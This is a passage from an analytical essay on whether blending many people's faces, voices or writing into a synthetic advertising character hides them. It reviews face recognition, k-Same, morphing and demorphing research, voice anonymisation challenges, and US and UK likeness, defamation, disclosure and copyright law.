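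A face recognition program compares two photographs by turning each into an embedding and measuring the angle between the embeddings. Many programs use the cosine of that angle as a similarity score, which is 1 when the embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the score is above a threshold, the program reports a match. Programs that recognise voices work in much the same way.

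The program can make two kinds of mistake: matching two different people, or failing to match two photographs of the same person. A higher threshold reduces false matches but causes more missed ones. European border guidelines recommend a threshold at which 1 in 1,000 pairs of strangers matches. *Multiple-Identity Image Attacks Against Face-based Identity Verification* (Andrews, Tanay and Griffin, 2019) tested three programs at this threshold on photographs with varied poses and lighting, and the programs accepted 82 to 84% of genuine pairs. Newer programs do better on some collections of photographs. *FDeID-Toolbox* (Wei, Yu and Zhao, 2026) reports 98.4% for ArcFace on photographs from the web.

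One false match in 1,000 comparisons may be tolerable at a border gate, where the program compares each traveller with one passport photograph. But if somebody searched for Mira's face among ten million photographs of strangers, the same rate would produce about 10,000 false matches. A match is therefore weak evidence that a person was a source, even if the resemblance is real.

### Averaging k faces

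The best-known guarantee for blended faces comes from k-Same, a method for sharing surveillance video without exposing the people in it. Newton, Sweeney and Malin applied k-anonymity to pictures in *Preserving Privacy by De-identifying Facial Images* (2003; journal version 2005). Their program picks a face, finds the k most similar faces in the collection (counting the face itself), and replaces each of them with the group's pixel-by-pixel average, then repeats this with the remaining faces.

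They proved that no recognition software, existing or future, can link a published face to the right original more than one time in k. Suppose k is five, and identical copies of one face replace the faces of Ana and four other people. A program that answers "Ana" for every copy will be right once, and it can't do better because nothing distinguishes the copies.

The proof covers the case where a program finds all five sources. It still can't tell which copy replaced which person, so the limit of one in five holds. So k-Same doesn't guarantee that nobody will recognise the people in an average. If a camera filmed all five entering the same clinic, anyone who recognised all five would learn that Ana had been there, just as Owen's neighbour learned his diagnosis without finding his record.

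Newton and colleagues tested the method on portraits from the 1990s, using an early recognition program. With k = 100, the program identified the right person about 0.4% of the time, below the 1% limit. The simpler disguises they tested did much worse. A bar over the eyes cut recognition to 2%, but it returned to 100% when the attacker's own photographs had the same bar. Later disguises were also vulnerable to attackers who adapt. In *Fantômas* (2022), software trained to undo face anonymisation at least partly succeeded in 11 of 15 cases.

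The one-in-k guarantee assumes that the collection contains one photograph of each person. In *Towards Real-World Face De-Identification*, Gross and Sweeney tested k-Same on 203 people, each with three expressions, and recognition stayed well above 1/k. If a collection has three pictures of Ana, they are probably one another's nearest neighbours, so an average of three pictures may include only hers. k-Same also needs the whole collection in advance, which makes it unsuitable for a street camera that films unknown passers-by.

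Later methods kept parts of the idea. One aligned the faces better, which removed the ghostly double edges that averaging leaves. *k-Same-Net* (2019) replaced averaging with a generative model, but its formal guarantee still covers only a closed set of people. According to the survey *Face De-Identification* (2026), the generative model learned from a separate set of people, so those people are the sources of its replacement faces. *IdentityDP* (2021) proposed differential privacy instead of groups of faces.

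Wei and colleagues tested a version of k-Same that disguises a face by averaging its k nearest neighbours in a reference collection. With k = 5, ArcFace matched 3.5% of the disguised faces to the original person, down from 98.4%. Raising k to 10 barely changed this figure but weakened protection on another measure, as the share of faces below the recognition threshold fell from 71% to 55%. Averaging more faces therefore doesn't always hide someone better. Neither measure shows whether ArcFace would recognise the neighbours whose faces went into the average.

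### Two people in one portrait

A morph is a blend of faces, usually two, that looks like everyone in it. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that modern face recognition will often match a morph to each person in it, so two people could share one identity document.

Andrews and colleagues explain this with geometry. The embeddings of two unrelated faces are typically about 90 degrees apart, so a perfect blend would lie about 45 degrees from each. Two ordinary photographs of the same person are often 40 to 60 degrees apart, so the blend is about as close to each source as another photograph of that source would be. A threshold strict enough to reject the blend would also reject many pairs of photographs that do show the same person.

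Researchers calculated where perfect blends of two people's faces would lie and compared them with new photographs of both people. About 95% of the blends matched both people when the photographs were posed portraits, and about 40% did when pose, lighting and age varied. The researchers also morphed 10,000 pairs of posed portraits. These morphs matched both people less often than the perfect blends did, but still more often than not.

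*Are GAN-based Morphs Threatening Face Recognition?* (2022) compared three recognition systems and found that those better at recognising faces were also more vulnerable to morphs. A program that can recognise someone despite a new haircut or different lighting can probably also recognise them in a blend.

Morphs are strong evidence against premise 2 for small blends. A k-Same average with k = 2 is a morph of two similar people, so it can match both of them and still satisfy the one-in-two guarantee.

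### Recovering the original faces

Demorphing goes further and tries to reconstruct the faces behind a morph. This is easier for somebody who already has a photograph of one person. If a morph $m$ is the exact average of photographs $a$ and $b$, then

$$b = 2m - a$$

which is the same subtraction that exposed the sixth engineer's salary. Real morphs are messier because the software also bends the faces into a common shape. In *Conditional Identity Disentanglement for Differential Face Morph Detection* (2021), researchers had a photograph of one contributor and generated pictures of the other. A commercial recognition program matched these pictures to the second person more often than to the first, with a match rate 23.4% higher.

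Without a reference photograph, the two original faces can't be uniquely recovered from a morph. If a point in the morph has a brightness of 140, the originals could have been 130 and 150, or 100 and 180, so software has to choose a plausible pair of faces. *Facial De-morphing* (2022) is, by its own account, the first attempt to do this from a single image. The methods that followed it often returned two near-copies of the morph. *Facial Demorphing from a Single Morph Using a Latent Conditional GAN* (2025) reports much better results after training on artificial faces and testing on real ones. *Enhancing Single-Image Facial Demorphing using Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) adds a model that extracts facial attributes from the morph to guide the reconstruction of both faces.

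It's hard to say how well any of this would work on an unknown person's face. *Metric for Evaluating Performance of Reference-Free Demorphing Methods* (2025) describes tests in which the people in the test morphs also appeared in the training data, so a program could succeed partly by memorising their faces. *diffDemorph* (2025) aims to work on unseen faces, but its test morphs come from FRLL, a collection of only 102 people. *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (2025) lists standard sets of 1,000 to 2,175 morphs made from FRLL, but these are less informative than their size suggests because they reuse the same faces.

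Subtraction also becomes much less useful as a blend grows. Suppose someone has 3,999 of the 4,000 photographs averaged to make Mira's face. They could multiply the average by 4,000 and subtract the photographs they have to recover the last one. But picture files usually store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Rounding can move the average by up to 0.5, and multiplying by 4,000 turns that into an error of up to 2,000. With two photographs, the error is at most 1. Averaging over large patches would shrink the error but would also blur most of the detail that makes a face recognisable.

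### Three or more faces

Researchers have rarely tested larger blends. *StableMorph* (2025) notes that most studies use two people because that is the more realistic scenario for fraud. But geometry gives a rough prediction. If k embeddings are all at right angles to one another, their average has a similarity to each of them of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}$$

Suppose that a new photograph of a source has a similarity of 0.6 to the photograph in the blend. The new photograph's similarity to the blend is then $0.6/\sqrt{k}$:

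| People in the blend | Similarity to the photograph used | Similarity to a new photograph |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 4,000 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

*Not All Similarity Is Leakage* (Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues, 2026) gives a threshold of 0.23 for one recognition program at the border setting. At that threshold, a new photograph of one contributor would typically match a blend of up to six people, and the photograph used in the blend would match with up to 18. These numbers are rough estimates, because averaging pixels doesn't produce exactly the average embedding and real faces aren't all equally different.

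Among these studies, only *Turning a Vulnerability into an Asset*, by Drozdowski, Rathgeb and Busch, directly tested larger blends, though its purpose was to speed up searches of a face database. They blended the portraits of 400 people in groups of two, four or eight, then used a new photograph of each person to find the blend that contained them. With pairs, the blend that ArcFace ranked first out of 200 was the right one about 95% of the time. To include the right blend 95% of the time, they had to keep the top 7 of 100 blends for groups of four, and the top 15 of 50 for groups of eight.

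Even a blend of eight faces retains some information about each person, since face comparison needs a shortlist of 15 of the 50 blends, while guessing would need about 48. But those 15 blends contain 120 people, so the shortlist is far from identifying anyone. For an even average of 4,000 faces like Mira's, premise 2 seems to hold for ordinary face comparison, although membership inference might still work.

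### Faces from generative models

A generative model may weight its sources unevenly, and some of the faces it generates may closely resemble one person. Webster and colleagues found such faces in 2021. Borsukiewicz and colleagues describe another early study, by Tinsley and colleagues, which used five recognition programs to compare 69,372 generated faces with 57,094 real ones. It found limited leakage of real identities, and the results varied between the programs.

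Much of the later work concerns synthetic face datasets, which developers use to train recognition programs without collecting more photographs of real people. Audits of these datasets typically look for the closest real photograph to each synthetic face and count the pair as a leak if its similarity is above the threshold. *Beyond Real Faces* (2025), an audit by several of the same researchers, found the most apparent leakage in IDNet and IDiffFace.

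In 2026, Borsukiewicz and colleagues showed that this method is unreliable. They applied it to nine synthetic datasets and four collections of real photographs. In two of those collections, all or nearly all the synthetic faces had a match, even when the model that generated them had not been trained on that collection. The results also depended on the program used. For one pair of datasets, one program flagged 0.3% of the synthetic faces and another flagged 97.4%.

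Chance probably explains much of this. One of the two collections has 494,000 photographs, so a threshold that wrongly matches one stranger in 1,000 would produce nearly 500 false matches for every synthetic face. But some programs had much lower rates on other large collections, so the kind of photograph matters too.

Their alternative measures how close each synthetic face is to its nearest real face and, as a baseline, how close each real face is to the nearest face of somebody else. The score is the percentage chance that a randomly chosen synthetic face has a closer match than a randomly chosen real face. A score of 50 means that synthetic faces are no closer to real people than real strangers are to one another.

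Synthetic datasets usually contain many pictures of each invented person, so the researchers also averaged the embeddings of each person's pictures and scored those averages. Three of the 36 comparisons then scored above 50: IDNet at 57, SFace2 at 69 and CemiFace at 93. In CemiFace, 5 of the 55 pictures of each invented person were copies of real photographs. Without these copies, single pictures scored 49, about what strangers would score, but the averages still scored 89.

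The difference matters for Mira because the company will show her from many angles in many advertisements. A single frame may resemble nobody in particular, even though the features that stay constant across hundreds of frames point to a real person. An assessment based on one publicity picture could miss that resemblance.

Borsukiewicz and colleagues also looked at the ten real photographs closest to each synthetic picture. These usually showed six to eight different people, and in most datasets a single person dominated the list for fewer than 5% of the pictures. The researchers conclude that most pictures draw on several identities. This is fairly weak evidence about where the faces came from, since the ten photographs closest to a stranger's face might also show several people. There are also many exceptions in a large dataset such as SFace2, where they make up 6.6% of the pictures, or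 about 69,000. A dataset that scores below 50 overall can still contain a few faces that are much too similar to a real person's.

### Hiding a voice among other voices

Averaging other speakers' embeddings is the most popular kind of baseline in the VoicePrivacy Challenge, according to *Inference Attacks for X-Vector Speaker Anonymization* (2025). Such a system could hide the identity of the actress who voices Mira.

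The challenge tests whether an attacker can still recognise the original speaker by comparing a disguised recording with other recordings of each suspect. The organisers set the match threshold so that the rate of false matches equals the rate of missed ones, and report that rate as the equal error rate. A rate of 0% means the attacker identifies every disguised recording, and 50% means they are guessing, as *Improving the Speaker Anonymization Evaluation's Robustness to Target Speakers with Adversarial Learning* (2025) explains.

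Whether a disguised voice can be recognised depends on what the attacker knows. An attacker who compares a disguised recording with ordinary ones may fail because the two sound so different. In *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge*, the attacker also has the anonymisation system. They disguise their own recordings of the suspects in the same way, then train a recognition program on disguised speech, so that they can compare one disguised recording with another.

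Even that attacker could have been stronger. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2025) invited teams to attack systems from the 2024 challenge, and the best entries cut the equal error rate by 25 to 44% relative to the organisers' attacker. A system that had scored 40% would drop to between 22 and 30%. The 2026 challenge uses a stronger attacker, trained beforehand on a large amount of converted speech, so *LiveAnon* (2026) reports its scores under the old and new rules separately. A high score therefore means only that the attackers tried so far have failed, whereas the k-Same proof covers every possible program.

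The challenge also scores each disguised recording by itself, while the actress would speak in every advertisement. An attacker with an equal error rate of 30% on one recording would have a rate of about 5% on ten recordings together, if the scores follow bell curves and the recordings provide independent evidence. Real recordings of one person aren't fully independent, so the attacker's improvement would probably be smaller, but a long campaign would still give her less protection than a single clip.

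### The voices in the average

These scores measure only whether the original speaker can be recognised, not whether the strangers whose voices were averaged can be. In *LiveAnon*'s tests, for example, a single real speaker's voice replaced every other voice, and the scores didn't measure whether anyone would recognise that speaker.

An average of 100 unrelated voices should be hard to match to any of them, as with faces. But a system that picks the voices least like the speaker's will tend to pick voices that resemble one another. If every pair of embeddings in the average has a similarity of $\rho$, the average has a similarity to each source of

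$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + (k-1)\rho}{k}}$$

With 100 deep voices and $\rho = 0.25$, the blend's similarity to each source is 0.51, compared with 0.10 for unrelated voices. It hardly falls further however many such voices the company adds. If a recognition program's threshold is below 0.5, the blend could match every source.

The blend could match other people just as easily. A deep-voiced man who isn't in the pool, but resembles its members as closely as they resemble each other, would have a similarity of 0.49 to the blend. He is in Frank's position, and the program could barely distinguish him from a source. So a large blend of similar people can reveal what its sources sound like without revealing who they were. The same applies to k-Same, which deliberately averages the most similar faces.

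### Friends and fans

People are much better at recognising faces they know than faces they don't, so tests with unfamiliar faces may understate how well a source's friends can recognise them in a blend. The psychologists Zhao and Bülthoff blended increasing numbers of faces and asked people to identify them. Participants could identify half of the faces in blends of three. They did better when they had the original images, according to the Max Planck Society's *How little information our brain needs to recognize a face*.

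Evidence on larger blends is limited here too. In an honours thesis, *Human ability to match synthesised faces to their constituent faces*, Chong (2017) showed 51 people line-ups of unfamiliar faces and blends of 2, 8 or 16 faces. They were most accurate with blends of eight. But accuracy covered both finding the blend when it was in the line-up and not mistaking a source face for it when it wasn't, so the result doesn't show how many faces must be blended before the sources become unrecognisable.

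Friends and fans also use information that a face or voice comparison ignores. Hollstein's *Tell me who you are and I'll recognise your face better* reports research at the University of Jena in which knowing about a person's life played a major part in how people learned and recognised faces. Someone watching Mira might notice an actor's habit of trailing off before a punchline, or know that the actor appeared in the phone company's previous campaign, and neither clue would affect the similarity score between two faces.

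Voice anonymisation deliberately leaves many of these clues in place. Systems in the 2024 VoicePrivacy Challenge had to preserve the speaker's words and emotional state. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* lists no privacy tests with human listeners for that year, although the 2020 and 2022 editions had them. A system could therefore score well even if the actress's friends still recognised her from her jokes.

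Context can also mislead people. A fan who hears a rumour that Mira was modelled on a certain actor may start to see that actor in Mira, even if the company never used the actor's work. To separate recognition from suggestion, a tester could show Mira to people who know a source well and to people who know similar-looking performers the company never used, without telling either group whom to look for.

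## Likeness law and composite people

Likeness law depends mainly on recognition, the first of the four questions about Mira's voice. In the United States, the main protection is the right of publicity. About 36 states recognise it in some form, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The Right of Publicity in the AI Age* (2023). A claimant generally has to show that a company used their identity for its own advantage, without consent, and that this harmed them, so Premise 1 of the blending argument is close to true here. But courts have found that some advertisements used a claimant's identity without containing the claimant's face or voice.

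### Recognition without a face or a voice

Lothar Motschenbacher was a racing driver whose cars were always red, with a narrow white pinstripe and an oval behind the number. In 1970 a cigarette company made a television commercial from a photograph of his car on a racetrack. He was driving, but his face wasn't visible, and the company had changed his number from 11 to 71. A trial judge ruled that the driver was anonymous. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, disagreed in *Motschenbacher v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co* (1974). It accepted that nobody could recognise the driver, but several viewers had recognised the car and concluded that Winston cigarettes sponsored it. The court added that if nobody could have identified him, the company would have taken nothing from him, which is premise 1.

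Ford's advertising agency wanted the singer Bette Midler to perform "Do You Want To Dance" in a commercial, but her manager refused. The agency then hired one of her former backup singers, Ula Hedwig, and told her to sound as much as possible like Midler's record. Friends of Hedwig's thought they were hearing Midler. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co* (1988), the Ninth Circuit held that California's likeness statute did not help Midler, because the voice in the commercial was Hedwig's. The court let her sue under judge-made law instead, but limited its ruling to the deliberate imitation of a distinctive, widely known voice to sell a product.

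*White v. Samsung* went further. Samsung's advertisement showed a robot in a blond wig, gown and jewellery, turning letters on a game board like the one on the television show *Wheel of Fortune*. The court found that the robot wasn't a "likeness" of the show's hostess, Vanna White, but that a jury could still find that Samsung had taken her identity (decision reprinted in Beebe, 2016, *Trademark Law*). The court's reasoning resembles the logic of quasi-identifiers. Many women wear gowns and jewellery, and some may turn letters on a board, but only White did so on that set. According to the University of Oregon's *Right to Publicity*, Midler eventually received $400,000 and White $403,000.

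Neither woman had to show that the advertiser had used a recording or photograph of her in the output. This gives odd results in the pitch example. Dana has no claim if nobody recognizes her voice in the average, even though she influenced it heavily. The company never recorded Frank, but he could probably sue if he were a famous singer and the company had adjusted the average until it sounded like him.

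California's statute is stricter about photographs. It covers a person only if someone looking "with the naked eye" can reasonably determine that the picture shows the person complaining. A morph wouldn't meet this test just because face recognition software may match it to both of its sources. The statute also gives no claim to people who appear only as members of a group, such as a crowd at a match. The legislature had real crowds in mind, but it would be strange to give a claim to someone who can't be made out in an average of 4,000 faces when a person visible in a crowd of that size has none.

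### Cloned voices

Two voice actors without Midler's fame have since won an important ruling. Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage sold recordings through the freelance site Fiverr to buyers who said they wanted them for research or test scripts. According to their lawsuit, the buyers worked for Lovo, a company that sells AI-generated voices, and Lovo then sold clones of both actors' voices under invented names. In *Lehrman v. Lovo* (2025), a federal judge in New York let them proceed under the state's Civil Rights Law, which forbids using a person's "name, portrait, picture or voice" for advertising or trade without written consent. Their contract and consumer protection claims also survived. The judge dismissed their trademark claims and most of their copyright claims, partly because copyright in a recording doesn't stop anyone from making a new recording that imitates the voice.

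Changing the actors' names therefore didn't protect Lovo. But each clone came from one person and sounded like that person. If Lovo had averaged Lehrman's voice with 99 others, Lehrman would have had to argue that the company "used" his voice for trade simply by processing it. The wording of the New York statute leaves some room for this argument, but the ruling gives it little support because the case concerned clones that people could recognise.

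### The NO FAKES Act

The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), a bill before Congress, would create a national right over digital replicas. Its current text defines a digital replica as a new, computer-generated and highly realistic representation that is "readily identifiable as the voice or visual likeness of an individual". The right would belong to everyone, famous or not. Anyone who knowingly made an unauthorised replica public could be liable, and so could anyone who offered a tool designed primarily to make replicas of specific people without their permission.

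In some ways, this is narrower than the judge-made law. Courts have allowed claims over a Samsung robot that was not a highly realistic likeness of White, singing by Hedwig that was not computer-generated, and a photograph of a red car that showed nobody's face.

Mira falls outside the bill if nobody can readily identify a person in her. The bill doesn't say who must be able to make the identification, so a court would have to decide whether recognition by a few close friends is enough. A morph of two people might be a replica of both, because the definition doesn't require the output to resemble only one person. The definition also doesn't require the maker to have used any material from the person depicted, so someone who looks exactly like Mira by chance could argue that she is a replica of them. The bill's knowledge requirement would protect the company at first. Once the company learned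 that it was showing an unauthorised replica, it could avoid liability by removing the advertisement as soon as practicable.

The NO FAKES Act is not yet law. The law firm Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* describes the bill as the fourth version in roughly three years. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June 2026, although three senators raised free-speech concerns, according to Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right*. In late November, Galindo's *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act* (2026) reported that the head of one of Hollywood's largest talent agencies was still pressing Congress to pass it.

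### When one feature stands out

Suppose the company averages 4,000 faces to make Mira, then gives her a famous comedian's lopsided grin. Under the Ninth Circuit's decisions, what matters is whether the audience connects Mira with the comedian, even though he supplied very little of her face. The grin alone might not be enough, but the grin together with his catchphrase and usual costume probably would be, at least in California.

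The app Reface makes composites of this kind by letting users put their own faces on the bodies of celebrities. Kyland Young, who had appeared on the reality show *Big Brother*, sued the app's developer for using pictures of him to promote the paid version. The developer argued that the new pictures were creative enough to count as protected speech. According to Quinn Emanuel, the trial judge refused to dismiss the case even though Young's face had been replaced, because the finished picture still showed the rest of his body in the setting that had made him famous.

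The actors' union SAG-AFTRA dealt with the same problem by contract. Its 2023 agreement with the film and television studios has a rule for synthetic performers, meaning computer-generated figures that look like human performers but aren't recognisable as any real one. A producer needs a performer's consent if the figure has a main facial feature (eyes, nose, mouth or ears) recognisable as that performer's and the producer used the performer's name and that feature in a prompt. A producer who obtained the same mouth by carefully choosing training photographs, instead of naming the performer in a prompt, would not trigger the rule, though the performer might still have a right-of-publicity claim.

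The NO FAKES Act would be a weaker basis for a claim over a single feature. The bill covers a representation identifiable as a person's voice or visual likeness, and a court might well decide that a person's grin on a stranger's face does not meet that definition.

### When the prompt names several actors

The company could also ask an image generator for one actor's eyes, another's jaw and a third's way of smiling. The audience never sees the prompt, so the company could argue that it hasn't used anybody's name in advertising. When artists sued developers of image generators, the developers made the related argument that users type the names, much as they would into a search engine. That argument is less useful to the phone company because it typed the names itself.

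A saved prompt would be good evidence against the company because it would show that the company meant to imitate the actors. It would also make it hard for the company to deny the knowledge that both the California statute and the NO FAKES Act require. Midler's case relied on similar evidence, the agency's instructions to Hedwig, and Samsung's own side called its robot picture the "Vanna White" ad.

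But a prompt only shows what the company wanted, and the generator may have failed to produce it. If viewers recognise the first two actors and not the third, the first two may have claims and the third probably doesn't, even though the company named all three. Zhao and Bülthoff's experiment with blended faces suggests that this outcome is quite likely with so few sources. Naming ten actors instead of three would probably reduce the company's legal risk, although it would be using more people.

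### When the blend resembles nobody

Tilly Norwood, the computer-generated actress, is the best-known example of a figure not meant to depict any particular person. Eline Van der Velden, who founded the studio behind the character, has called Norwood a creative work and compared her to animation and puppetry. SAG-AFTRA answered that the character isn't an actor and objected to the training. The union also reminded producers who have signed its contracts that they must notify it and bargain before using a synthetic performer.

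Under the 2023 agreement, that duty applies when a synthetic performer takes a role that a human would otherwise have played. The agreement doesn't guarantee any payment, and it binds only producers who have signed it. Still, the union can demand negotiations without showing whose face went into the character, whereas a person suing under the right of publicity would have to show that their own face was used.

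The right of publicity gives very little protection to the people blended into such a figure. In *White*, the court wrote in a footnote that if Samsung had based its robot on a "generic" hostess, the advertisement would not have violated anyone's right of publicity. New York's highest court reached a similar result in 2018, when the actress Lindsay Lohan sued over a character in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. The court accepted that a computer-generated figure can count as a portrait, but found that this one depicted a generic modern young woman at the beach and that nobody could reasonably identify it as Lohan.

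Whether this gap is a mistake depends on what the right of publicity is for. In *How the Right of Publicity, Privacy, and Personhood Should Guide Judicial Skepticism*, Mundy-Jackson lists several justifications for treating it as property, including that celebrities deserve the value of the work they put into their public image, that companies shouldn't profit from someone else's effort, and that consumers shouldn't be misled about who endorses a product. The concern about misleading consumers gives no reason to protect Mira's sources, since nobody will think that any of them recommends the phone company. The other two justifications might, because many of the sources worked hard on the performances the company collected.

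That argument goes further than existing law, though. The court in *White* said that the law protects a celebrity's identity whether fame came from ability or from "dumb luck", so it was protecting the commercial value of being recognised, not rewarding work as such. Mira may be valuable because she is pleasant to look at and doesn't have to be paid, but her value doesn't come from anyone's fame.

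A performer who resembles the finished character by chance, as Briony Monroe may, is in a different position from the people it was made from. Some California decisions allow claims over unintentional uses of a person's identity. But those decisions concern publications that refer to the claimant, and it is doubtful that a face refers to someone its makers had never heard of. The dissent in *White* gave the example of Christian Slater, a young actor whom newspapers kept comparing to Jack Nicholson. It would be absurd if Nicholson could stop Slater from appearing in commercials.

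### Laws that require disclosure

New York and California have made the identity question much less important for advertisements. New York's law, in force since June 2026, requires advertisers to state conspicuously that an advertisement contains a synthetic performer if they know it does. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. California followed in September 2026 with a law that SAG-AFTRA supported. It requires advertisements shown in the state to disclose AI-generated actors, according to Law360's *Calif. AI Law Requires Ads To Disclose 'Synthetic Performers'*.

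In New York, the law covers Mira partly because nobody can recognise a real performer in her. The phone company can't escape it by adding more sources, since that would only make her fit the definition better.

But these laws mainly protect viewers. They give Mira's sources no payment and no power to refuse, and a synthetic label doesn't show them whether their photographs were used to create her. New York also exempts audio advertisements, so the company could use her voice on the radio without a label. Fines of this size are negligible for a large advertiser, although a visible label might make some companies reluctant to replace actors.

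### The British proposal

Performers in the United Kingdom want a broader right than the law now gives them. On 30 November 2026, their union Equity published a letter signed by Judi Dench, Cate Blanchett and others that urged the government to introduce "personality rights" against unauthorised deepfakes (Euronews, *Judi Dench and Cate Blanchett among actors urging UK government to take*, 2026). The rights would cover appearance, voice, mannerisms and movement (Inquisitr, *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights*, 2026). Professional performers could license their likeness for agreed uses and periods, and everyone could object to unauthorised replicas and false attribution. The government has promised a consultation on digital replicas before the end of the year.

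These rights would cover some blends. If Mira had an averaged face but walked exactly like one well-known actor, that actor could complain about the walk. The more traits a law protects, the more ways one source can remain recognisable. But a right against replicas still requires a person whom the output replicates, so it would not help Mira's thousands of sources if none of them were recognisable. The letter's signatories also accuse AI companies of stealing artistic works for training. That complaint applies to blends, but it concerns copyright, and personality rights as Equity describes them would not resolve it.

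### Fictional characters and groups

Courts have long dealt with written composites in defamation cases. A claimant must show that readers would understand a damaging statement to be about them, and can sometimes do so even if the name was changed. In *Bindrim v. Mitchell* (1979), a novelist attended a psychologist's nude group therapy sessions, then wrote about a fictional therapist who ran similar ones. The character had a different name, profession and appearance. A California appeals court still upheld damages, because people who knew the real sessions had recognised the psychologist.

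Blending can make defamation worse. Suppose a novelist bases one character on three doctors, one of whom once stole drugs from a hospital. Readers who recognise one of the innocent doctors in the character may believe that she was the thief. Material from other people usually helps the company in a likeness case, because it makes each source harder to recognise, but in a defamation case it may lead readers to believe something false and damaging about one of them.

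An invented person can also resemble a real one. In 1910 Britain's House of Lords upheld damages for a barrister called Artemus Jones, after a newspaper published a humorous article about an imaginary churchwarden of that name. The paper said it had not meant him, but people who knew him thought the article was about him. American law now generally requires some fault by the publisher, so a claim based on an innocent coincidence would be unlikely to succeed there.

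Whether members of a group can sue over a statement about the group depends partly on its size. A book published in 1952 made sexual allegations about employees of the Neiman-Marcus department store in Dallas. In *Neiman-Marcus v. Lait*, a federal court let salesmen sue over an allegation about "most" of a staff of 25, but it dismissed the claims of saleswomen, who belonged to a group of 382. American courts often treat about 25 as the practical limit, though a member of a larger group may still be able to sue if the circumstances point to that person.

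As with k-anonymity, a larger group offers more protection, in this case to the publisher. But defamation law also covers a case that k-anonymity misses. Owen's neighbour couldn't tell which of three medical records was his, yet all three patients had hepatitis. If someone falsely wrote that all three patients in a small, known group had hepatitis, each of them could say the statement was about them without having to show which sentence or record was theirs.

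### Wording on sexual images

The US Take It Down Act of 2025 covers AI-generated intimate images only if they depict an "identifiable individual". The person's face, likeness or another distinguishing characteristic, such as a unique birthmark, must appear in connection with the image. One recognisable feature may therefore be enough, but a composite adult who resembles nobody falls outside the definition.

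Some laws on images of children do not require an identifiable real child. The US federal definition of child pornography covers images altered to show an identifiable minor and, separately, computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from those of a real minor. A related offence on obscene images expressly applies even if the minor depicted does not exist. English law has a comparable provision covering an "imaginary child". Premise 1 is false under rules like these, so blending does not protect a publisher. Legislators wrote them to prevent more than the exposure of a particular person.

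### The case for narrow likeness rights

There are good reasons to hesitate before giving every source a right over any blend that used their likeness. Judge Alex Kozinski gave most of them in his dissent in *White*. He noted that viewers thought of White because of the *Wheel of Fortune* set, and that a monkey in a wig would have reminded them of her just as well. In his view, the majority had given her a right over what she did for a living. By the same reasoning, an advertisement showing an astronaut stepping onto the moon might need Neil Armstrong's permission. He also worried that employers might avoid new performers whom an established star found too similar.

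The majority had already answered similar free-speech worries, which another judge had raised in an earlier dissent. It wrote that its decision was about advertising, which works by exploiting fame, and that the First Amendment would block most claims against parody and other expressive work. The NO FAKES Act similarly excludes news, commentary, satire and parody, along with some documentary and biographical uses. Kozinski replied to the majority that comedy and commerce are hard to separate, since people in the entertainment business make jokes for money. He seems right about Samsung's advertisement, which was funny only because the hostess was a robot.

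The objection is much stronger against a right based on having contributed to a blend. Novelists build characters from people they have met, and actors study other actors. If each contributor could forbid the result, a novelist who based a detective on thirty police officers would need thirty permissions, and one refusal could stop the book. Mira's company would need several thousand permissions. A law could avoid some of these problems by covering only advertisements made with software from collected recordings and photographs, and by giving the sources a claim to payment instead of a veto. But it would no longer be a likeness law, because a source could be paid for a face in which nobody would recognise them.

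## Artistic and literary style drawn from several authors

Mira's lines draw on the scripts of thousands of writers, and the phone company could also have an image generator paint her surroundings in a blend of several illustrators' styles. Those writers and illustrators would mostly have to rely on copyright, which doesn't protect style, so their complaint can fail even if the company imitates only one of them and everyone can tell who it is.

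### Style, work, genre and signature

A work is a particular thing somebody made, such as a script or a painting. A style is harder to define. *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models* (Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) uses the word for the overall characteristics of a picture that people identify with an artist or movement, including its colours, brushwork and composition. *Rethinking Artistic Copyright Infringements in the Era of Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Moayeri, Basu and colleagues, 2024) adds that these elements recur together across a body of work, although any single work may lack some of them.

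A genre is a set of conventions that many people share, such as those of the detective story. A signature is whatever lets someone tell one artist from all others, and it needn't be part of the style. If a painter painted only one harbour, people could recognise the painter's work from its subject.

Suppose Nora, one of Mira's writers, is known for characters who abandon a joke halfway and then apologise for it. Each of her scripts is a work, the abandoned jokes are part of her style, and the genre is comedy. As long as nobody else writes this way, the habit is also her signature. If enough people imitate her, it will stop being her signature, even though her own writing hasn't changed.

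### What copyright covers

US copyright protects expression but not ideas. Anyone may write about a detective who solves murders by cooking, but they may not copy another author's sentences or a detailed enough sequence of scenes and characters. In a 1930 case about a play, Judge Learned Hand observed that one can describe a plot in more and more general terms until the description no longer covers anything protected, and that nobody had ever been able to say exactly where this happens.

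A claimant must own the copyright in a work and show that the defendant copied from it. The defendant's version must also be substantially similar to the original, meaning that it takes too much protected expression. Courts in the western states usually test this in two steps. They first compare specific elements of the two works, leaving out ideas and stock material, and then consider whether an ordinary observer would find the works similar as a whole.

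Style is not protected by itself, but it can matter when a court compares two works. In 1987 a court in New York held that a film poster infringed Saul Steinberg's magazine cover of Manhattan. The court treated the shared style as significant, but the poster also copied the cover's layout and details of particular buildings.

An infringement claim depends on comparison with particular works, so blending can affect the outcome. A script that takes a little from each of a thousand other scripts may take too little from any one of them to infringe.

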